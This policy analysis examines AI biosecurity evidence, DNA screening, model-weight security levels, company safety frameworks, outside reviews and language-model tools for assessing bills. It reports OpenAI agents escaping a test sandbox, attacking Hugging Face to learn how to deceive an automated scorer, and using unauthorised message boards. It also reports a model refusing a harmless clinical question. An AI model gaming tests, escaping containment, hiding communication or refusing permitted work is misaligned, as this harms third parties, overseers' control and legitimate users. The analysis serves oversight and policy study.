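The participants used models from mid-2025 and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that this matters a great deal. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out where the participants had gone wrong.

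They focused on one core task that began with a choice people could work out on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a correct approach in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56), and bad advice explained part of the failure.

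Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If good advice had let all 60 people who started the task reach the practical stage, and 41% of them had succeeded, 25 would have completed it instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who found the right approach despite bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one task, and nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. But it is a good reason not to use the 2025 result as evidence that current models are safe.

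### Forecasting what a policy would change

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, and how policies would change that risk. The expert surveys described earlier did not cover the effects of specific policies.

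| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI models reach several specified capabilities | 1.5% |
| The same capabilities, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The policy's expected effect is the difference between the last two rows, 1.1 percentage points a year. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so 100,000 deaths equal a loss of $1 trillion, and the two measures together would be worth up to $11 billion a year. If the experts had overestimated the risk fivefold but were right about the share that the measures would remove, the measures would be worth up to $2.2 billion a year.

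It is harder to say whether the second row already describes the present situation. One of the specified capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and the latest models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test suggest they can now do this. But the trial showed that a high score on such a test may not lead to success in a laboratory.

The institute also checked how well people could predict the trial's outcome. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The table gives the median forecast for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

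| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Although there were only 17 of them, the result gives an analyst some reason to discount specialists' estimates of novice uplift, including the 1.5% figure.

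When 65 of the respondents learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise their estimates, to a median of 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. By Bardach's test, a repeat is worth funding because its result could change a decision. At $1 trillion per outbreak, an increase in risk from 0.2% to 0.7% would add $5 billion a year in expected losses.

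### Why the companies did not wait

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic had done so for Claude Opus 4 before the trial's first session, and the trial's results did not appear until February 2026. The companies based their decisions mainly on tests of the models.

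The later result doesn't show that they were wrong. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year, including the cost of the research it obstructs, and an epidemic would cost $1 trillion. The safeguard would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly probability of an epidemic by one in 50,000. A trial with 153 participants couldn't detect or rule out an effect that small.

However, the same arithmetic could justify almost any precaution, and a company can nearly always say that it "cannot rule out" a danger. A developer should therefore state in advance what evidence would lead it to relax a safeguard. For example, it might require a trial of its current model in which the upper end of the interval for uplift is below 1.5.

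Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking six AI models a question about clinical diagnostics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, with a notice that it had stronger safeguards because it was more capable than earlier models. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist rated the best open-weight answers above Opus 5's.

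This was one harmless question with one judge, so it does not show that open-weight models would help with a weapon. But it illustrates a limit on what a company can achieve alone. If a comparable model without safeguards is available, a refusal inconveniences honest researchers and may not stop anyone else.

### What governments can do about synthetic DNA

Governments can also control access to the physical materials. Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, who can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check that customers have a legitimate purpose. Screening helps whether the customer got the idea from an AI model or a textbook, so governments can support it without knowing how much uplift AI provides. The trial did not test screening, because the researchers supplied the materials.

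US screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. Gammack, writing from a supplier's point of view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that voluntary guidance was not enough because screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it may win the business.

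On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced an earlier set of funding conditions with a new policy on buying synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems and test suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

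For Congress, this policy is now the baseline. The next table compares it with three other options.

| Option | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: screening as a condition of federal funding | It already has verification and penalties | Suppliers with only private customers need not screen |
| A law that covers every supplier | It comes closest to the mandatory screening in the 2025 forecasts | It cannot bind suppliers that sell only abroad |
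| Mandatory safeguards on AI models | The forecasters expected them to reduce risk alongside screening | They are hard to enforce on models that people have downloaded |
| More money for vaccines and hospitals | It also helps in natural outbreaks | It limits the damage but does not prevent an attack |

These options can be combined. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but also wants more investment in preparedness.

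A law covering all suppliers has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both groups have something to gain. The AI companies would bear little of the cost, and manufacturers that already screen would no longer lose orders to those that don't. They may still be right, but Congress should get its cost estimate from someone else. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulation, among the policy's risks.

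Foreign suppliers are a more serious difficulty. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China. Hopkins expects that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, which would extend the law's reach without a treaty. Companies without American customers would not have this incentive.

Governments also need to know whether screening works. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They add that legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. They work for Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the trial, but their targets are specific enough for others to check.

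They also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. This conflicts with the usual case for transparency. If NIST published each supplier's test results, customers could put pressure on weak suppliers, but attackers could also find those suppliers. NIST could instead give the results only to suppliers and regulators, much as the minister in the incident-reporting example could keep reports confidential. But NIST would first have to run the tests, and under the policy that depends on funding it may not receive.

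## Advice to AI companies: security levels and safety frameworks

AI developers often have to choose safeguards without any law to guide them, and two pieces of outside advice have influenced their choices. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers publish safety frameworks stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In 2024 RAND described five levels of security against model theft.

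### A client that holds the evidence

A developer can let an analyst it hires see data that governments often cannot, but it may also decide what the analyst examines and whether anyone else reads the result. The developer wants an answer within weeks, because competitors may release a similar model first.

OpenAI's instructions to METR in 2025 show how much the client can shape the advice. OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could make its model gpt-oss-120b dangerous by retraining it, and it asked METR (2025) to review the method. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved or added to the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to the researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises the company's leaders.

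The time limit made the advice usable but ruled out some of the best evidence, such as an eight-week laboratory trial like the one that tested novices with AI. A government can commission such a trial and legislate a year later, but a developer that wants one has to start it well before the model is ready.

### From 38 threats to five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how to stop someone from stealing a model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the report, and no developer was a client. A thief who has the weights can run the model cheaply and without the developer's restrictions. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but RAND puts the computing cost of using a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

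The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and listed 38 methods of attack. They included a method if there was public evidence that someone had used it successfully. Failing that, they accepted testimony from several experts, or a majority view that the method was new but likely to work.

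The experts then helped score each method from 1 to 5 on how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it in a single operation. They saw tentative scores, suggested corrections and later met in workshops. This process resembles a Delphi study without the anonymity, so a senior expert may have swayed the others. Most of the experts also commented on fewer than half of the methods.

The scores determined the security level at which most defences first appear. Suppose an attack method scores 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the five classes of attacker, from weakest to strongest. The third class is the weakest with a realistic chance of success, so the defence against this method first appears at level 3. The researchers adjusted the results with the experts, because defences affect one another.

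| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence | Agreement among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None specified | High |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | None specified | High |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Two | Disagreement about details |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Four | Deep disagreement |
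| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight | Deep disagreement |

Some experts thought the measures in level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged level 5 impossible at the time and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

### What the levels let an executive decide

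Executives given a list of security measures have to judge things they may not understand, such as whether one kind of access control is better than another. With security levels, they can start by deciding which attackers the company must be able to stop, and leave the measures to the security team. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 2 can see what it must add to reach level 3. Outsiders can also use the levels to compare companies. RAND observes that organisations left to define their own requirements can reach wildly different ideas of good security.

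A company still has to choose among the levels, and it may choose one that is too low if it considers only its own losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving from level 2 to level 3 costs $60 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 4%. If a theft would cost the company $500 million, the move saves it an expected $30 million a year, which is less than the move costs, so the company will stay at level 2. If the theft would also do $2 billion of damage to other people, the total expected saving is $150 million a year and the move is clearly worthwhile overall.

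Security can also slow down research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the model weights, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Only executives can settle this disagreement, since they decide how much research speed to give up. They should also not treat a security level as an average score. Excellent software security does not make up for careless personnel security, because a thief needs only one weakness to steal the weights.

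RAND calls its security levels a source of information, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since turned the fifth level into requirements for data centres, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-step structure to research secrets, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. The levels supply only requirements. In a separate study of sectors such as nuclear power and health care, RAND found that getting companies to comply takes clear requirements but also capable institutions, verification and enforcement.

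### Who adopted the levels

Google DeepMind made the most direct use of RAND's work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares 12 companies' frameworks, quotes Google DeepMind's recommendation of security level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. Google DeepMind also says the whole field must adopt level 4, but leaves open what it would do if other companies did not.

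Level 2 security is surprisingly low for a model that could help someone make a weapon. This level is not designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level. Google DeepMind can also use weaker security than recommended if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, weak security across the industry would count as adequate.

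The coding company Magic promised to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations once its models became proficient in dangerous areas. Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which closely resembles RAND's third level. But Microsoft does not credit RAND in the passages METR quotes, and security specialists could have come up with that description independently.

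### How safety frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one in September of that year. By the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Sixteen companies promised at the summit to evaluate their models for severe risks and apply the necessary safeguards, and four more later made the same promise.

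Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published related documents that did not cover severe risks from advanced models in the same way. A 60% publication rate is respectable for a voluntary commitment, though the companies that ignored the commitment faced no penalty.

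METR counts how many of the 12 frameworks contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A plan to update the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
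| Testing that brings out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Every company promises oversight and updates, which require little effort. Fewer promise to halt development or to test a model as hard as an attacker would, the commitments most likely to delay a product. The count of eight also treats strong and weak promises alike. It includes both the Emirati company G42, which writes that it must pause development if it cannot reach the required security level, and NVIDIA, which mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

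Companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor already offered a model that gave the same help, a new Meta model might not cross Meta's threshold, but it would still cross OpenAI's. Meta's test is closer to a measure of marginal risk, but it lets each company justify a release by citing its competitors' models.

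xAI relies more on numbers. It accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. Outsiders can check such a number more easily than a phrase like "meaningful assistance". But a precise threshold can still be a poor one, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

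### From promises to legal duties

California's SB 53 gives published frameworks legal force but sets no minimum standard for them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's duties, is more demanding. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may continue to develop or sell a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

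The California and EU approaches have different weaknesses. A developer in California can weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version. A signatory in the EU cannot remove the condition that risk be acceptable, but it is the first to judge what is acceptable.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's earlier framework, version 2.2, contained one of the clearest commitments to stop training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could provide, the company would pause training any model at least as capable until that security was in place.

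The next version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On its policy page, Anthropic describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite based on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

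The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do little good. If a less careful competitor is only weeks behind, the dangerous capability arrives at almost the same time, and the company that paused has less money and influence to make it safer. This is a serious argument, and the original promise did not account for it.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported the news under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), which suggests an objection that is also serious. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt a company most, which is when a competitor is close behind. The new condition removes the promise in that situation. If several leading companies adopted the same condition and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause, even if all of them considered their safeguards inadequate. Each would be acting reasonably given what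 the others were doing, which is a good argument for a rule that binds them all.

The risk reports may still be useful. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, so an outsider examined at least part of the company's reasoning. But a reviewer can only point out that a safeguard is inadequate, and under the new policy Anthropic can agree and still continue.

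### OpenAI reaches its highest level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In the version METR compared, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had no model at that level then, and expected to update the framework before it had one.

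On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. According to Reuters, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, after its agents broke into another company in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September the company named Astra its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities.

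The framework probably influenced these decisions, because OpenAI used the framework's categories, tightened its controls before the formal classification and restricted access. The evidence that the framework forced OpenAI to stop is weaker. The August pauses were partial, and the July incident gave the company another strong reason for them. The rule also allows work to resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and the framework lets OpenAI's chief executive make the final decision and accept the remaining risk. The release began 27 days after the first warning, so an outside reviewer would have had to be at work already to examine the safeguards before then.

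### The reviews after the Hugging Face incident

During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

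On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published a 91-page review. The OpenAI report names the security company CrowdStrike among the advisers who helped to validate its findings. The METR and Redwood review was separate, though it informed OpenAI's analysis.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the researchers' access in unusual detail. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two days, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.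 They couldn't read so much material in the time, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They warned that these agents were often unreliable.

The access led to a better explanation of the attack. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described an attempt to steal the test's answers. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could deceive it. A developer that believed the first account might have focused on hiding the answers better, which would not have addressed the main reason for the attack.

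However, OpenAI set the questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the subjects that the agreement excluded, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and whether the planned fixes were adequate. A board member or regulator would probably most want answers on these subjects. The reviewers also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check its claims.

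OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review except the general scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. The reviewers state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Such a statement is valuable because readers cannot otherwise know what is missing.

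The reviewers also admit they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but any reviewer who needs an invitation for the next investigation faces the same pressure, even if unpaid.

The next table compares the terms of three kinds of review.

| Review | What outsiders could examine | Control over publication |
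|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests before releasing GPT-5, 2025 | Early versions of the model, and access without safety filters | Testers needed no approval if they published after release and had tested the released model independently |
| METR's review of four developers, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence | Companies approved which non-public evidence appeared, but had no editorial control |
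| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Messages, transcripts and staff, over six days | OpenAI could remove non-public information, but not the scope and terms |

The first row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The second row describes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its publication terms come from Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. None of these arrangements let reviewers publish everything they saw. Some limits are reasonable, since a full account of a security failure could help future attackers.

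Others had less access than the reviewers. Hugging Face, the victim, asked for the agents' records, but OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release them when eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* appeared. Forlini notes that the company's report also omits OpenAI's instructions to the agents, which outsiders would need to judge how far those instructions contributed to the incident. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that US air crash investigators have, guaranteed by law if necessary.

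### Evaluators who stay inside

METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A company that wants to release a model within a month will find it hard to wait that long, which is an argument for having evaluators in place before anything goes wrong.

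Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Some evidence suggests the idea can work. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks earlier that year testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

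An embedded evaluator might also have caught OpenAI's problem earlier. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. But an evaluator who noticed this would have needed permission to investigate and someone to tell if OpenAI did nothing. The pledges would be most useful if evaluators could choose their own questions and report serious concerns to a regulator in confidence, even when the company has good reasons not to publish the details.

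## Policy analysis by language model

US federal and state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the last few years, more than analysts can easily read. In 2026, three research teams published methods for automating part of the analysis with language models. One method scores what a bill covers, another searches for promising combinations of policies, and the third predicts which rules will pass and whom they will help or harm.

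### Scoring what a bill covers

Carvão and colleagues want legislators to see quickly whether a bill is mostly about, say, export controls or consumer protection. They score each bill on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has a rubric, a weighted list of things to look for. The safety rubric gives 25% to testing, 15% each to incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight, and 10% each to whistleblower protections, third-party audits and protection from physical or mental harm.

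To build the rubrics, the team interviewed 24 experts for about half an hour each and analysed 91 laws, bills and other policies that it considered representative. The scoring uses an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software cuts a bill into overlapping 200-word passages, compares each passage with the definition of each rubric item, and keeps the highest similarity for each item. The weighted average of these similarities is the bill's score out of 100 for that attribute.

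This procedure measures what a bill is about rather than its legal effect. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a provision that requires something from one that exempts people from it. A bill that excused developers from third-party audits could therefore score as highly for audits as a bill that required them.

Even irrelevant texts get fairly high scores. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act scores 49 for antitrust, while the Sherman Act, the 1890 law on which US antitrust policy rests, scores 41. This is probably because the rubric describes competition in AI markets, so almost any text about AI resembles it a little. Comparing two bills on the same attribute is therefore risky.

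The weights make such comparisons even riskier. The next table shows the safety scores of three laws and bills, first with the published weights and then with five percentage points of weight moved from whistleblower protections to audits.

| | Published weights | Whistleblower protections 5%, audits 15% |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 58.23 | 56.91 |
| Secure AI Act | 58.12 | 57.67 |
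| EU AI Act | 58.08 | 58.19 |

The change reverses the order, and moving little more than half a percentage point would put the EU AI Act first. The experts could not settle the weights because they found the numbers too abstract to criticise, so the researchers relied partly on their own judgement. For example, they gave incident reporting 15% because interviewees strongly supported it, although it ranked ninth of ten themes in the safety documents. They explain this choice, but a minister who sees only the scores should treat all three as tied.

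The team checked its method mainly against its own labels. For 73 of the 91 policies, the scores matched the category the researchers had assigned. This is a weak test because the same 91 policies had shaped the rubrics. The researchers also classified 883 documents from the AGORA database and spot-checked the results against the database's subject tags, but they report no rate of agreement. They did not compare any score with what a law achieved, which they do not claim to measure.

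Carvão and colleagues also had six commercial language models score some of the same bills with the same rubrics. For safety, California's SB 53 got 50 from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 79 from Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 55 from the team's own method. For antitrust, five of the six models gave it 0, while the team's method gave it 48. The 0 seems closer to the truth because SB 53 has no rules on mergers or market dominance, though Carvão and colleagues argue that commercial models reduce a bill to its main theme. The comparison was also uneven because the prompt included at most 35,000 characters of each text, so the commercial models received only part of a long law such as the EU's Digital Markets Act. The published results also list SB 53 twice, with safety scores of 55 and 44 and no explanation for the difference.

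### Searching two billion combinations

A government with 31 possible measures can combine them in more than two billion ways. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) search for combinations that deserve closer study. They examine three harms that generative AI could cause in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public suggested the measures in an earlier study.

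The method starts with short stories, written by GPT-4 and set in the United States in 2029, in which the harm occurs. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrites each story as if a set of measures had become law. It also rates how severe the harm is and how many people it affects, before and after the change. Each set of measures then gets a score:

F = αM − βC + γD

M is the reduction in rated harm, C is the total cost of the measures, and D is their average popularity with the public. The analyst chooses the weights α, β and γ. The paper's four authors rated each measure's cost from 1 to 3 and marked it as nonviable if any of them considered it legally or technically impossible. A genetic algorithm starts with random sets of measures, combines the better ones, makes small random changes and repeats this until it stops finding improvements.

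| Weights on harm, cost and popularity | Average number of measures chosen | Average reduction in severity (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

The weights can determine whether the algorithm chooses a measure at all. Labels on AI-generated social media posts were the sixth most popular of the 31 measures against political manipulation. The experts marked them as nonviable because nobody can reliably identify all AI-generated content, so the algorithm could choose labels only when cost had no weight. The experts might have accepted a narrower measure, such as labels on posts made with the platform's own AI tools.

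Equal weights are not neutral, because the formula adds up the costs of the measures in a set but averages their popularity. Suppose a set contains one measure, that news publishers disclose their use of AI, with a cost of 1 and a popularity of 18.9. Adding school lessons on the harms of AI, with a cost of 1 and a popularity of 17.2, doubles the cost and lowers the average popularity to about 18. The lessons make the set score worse on both criteria, so the algorithm would include them only if they reduced harm enough to compensate. This helps to explain why equal weights usually produce a single measure. The researchers averaged popularity so that the algorithm would not simply choose every measure. That is reasonable, but a minister could not guess it from the words "equal weights".

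Barnett and colleagues checked the model against people by asking 109 US residents to rate 18 stories. o3-mini's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected. However, the ratings are opinions about fictional events. Nobody tried any of the measures, and how well they worked in a story depended on how o3-mini rewrote it. In one rewritten story about unemployment, newspapers must limit their use of AI. The articles become warmer and readers enjoy them more, but the journalist who lost her job has not returned to the newsroom. A model could rate that harm as less severe merely because the story is more cheerful.

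The table also calls for caution, because eleven measures reduce severity by only 0.09 points more than three do. The other eight may be nearly useless, or the ratings may be too crude to show their effect. When the researchers reran the algorithm with the same weights, it often recommended a different set of measures.

The researchers present the results as a starting point for discussion, and the method seems suited to that. A run costs $60 to $180 and takes a couple of days, so an analyst can repeat it and look for recurring measures. For political manipulation, 69% of the final sets required technology companies to be transparent about how they collect and use data.

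### Predicting which rules pass

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations with the historical record. It collects 1,233 laws, bills and other policy documents, along with dated evidence of earlier events and the past behavior of companies, agencies and other affected parties. Language models use this material to predict whether a rule will be adopted, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. The paper does not test whether a rule achieves its purpose.

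Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because so few AI bills pass. The researchers count 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 have become law. Always predicting failure would so far have been right more than 97% of the time. They therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on adopted rules and the accuracy on failed ones. Always predicting failure scores 50% on this measure.

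| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only, without a language model | 86% |
| Text of the rule | 80% |
| Text of the rule and earlier events | 89% |

A language model given the text of a rule did worse than a simple statistical method given only the rule's jurisdiction. When given information about earlier events, the model took much more work than the simple method and did only three percentage points better.

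A model may also reproduce an outcome from its training data instead of predicting it. To reduce this risk, the researchers used a main model whose training data ended in September 2021 and tested it on rules from 2024 onwards. But they found only three failed measures suitable for a fully controlled test, so they left that test out of their main results. They have also recorded 68 predictions about pending measures. These predictions will provide a better test after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

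The researchers checked predictions of who gains or loses against labels that human annotators had based on cited evidence. They scored the predictions with macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A single model that considered all the affected parties together scored 0.77. Separate models that each represented one party scored 0.65, or 0.70 after exchanging three rounds of messages. Additional training on past cases raised a smaller model's score from 0.60 to 0.72. The paper also reports a score of 0.85, but a language model wrote some of the labels in that test.

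A simulated negotiation can be persuasive but inaccurate. In an example based on the 2022 US controls on chip exports, the model representing the US government first proposed extending the controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips. Negotiating with a model representing chipmakers then led it to a more moderate position. The real government extended the controls to those chips in October 2023, so the negotiation made the simulation less accurate.

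The instructions given to a model can also determine its answer. When the researchers simulated coalitions between governments and companies, none of the 77 coalitions crossed the US-China divide. When they told the models to look for partners across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions crossed it. An analyst could use the first result to dismiss cooperation with China or the second to recommend it, and a reader who had not seen the prompts could not tell why the results differed.

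### References that do not exist

Language models can also invent plausible sources, because they generate text that is likely to follow what came before. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 the Australian government had paid for a report on its system of welfare penalties. According to the Associated Press, the report cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

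Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the errors and alerted the media. The corrected version disclosed that the team had used a generative AI tool, though Deloitte did not say at the time whether the tool had caused the errors. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. This is not very reassuring, because either the false references had supported the recommendations, and removing them should have weakened the case, or they had only made the report look better researched than it was.

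### Checks an analyst can make

Someone should open every source and find the passage that supports the claim, because a report can cite a real source for a claim that isn't in it. A small sample is not enough, because if ten of a report's 200 references are invented, a random check of 20 has about a one in three chance of missing all ten. Checking all 200 at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is reasonable for a report that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

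Analysts should also publish their rubrics, weights and prompts and name the model they used. The ranking of the three laws and bills above was easy to recalculate because Carvão and colleagues published their weights and detailed scores. However, their online prototype scores bills with commercial models instead of the method they developed, so its scores could be very different from those in the paper. Analysts can run several reasonable prompts, then report the range of answers and the smallest change in the weights that would alter the ranking.

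Testing a method on documents with known answers can expose its faults before anyone relies on it. An analyst who scored the Sherman Act first would see that antitrust scores were unreliable, and could then try a bill that exempts companies from audits. Comparing the method with a simple baseline is just as useful, as the result for jurisdiction alone shows.

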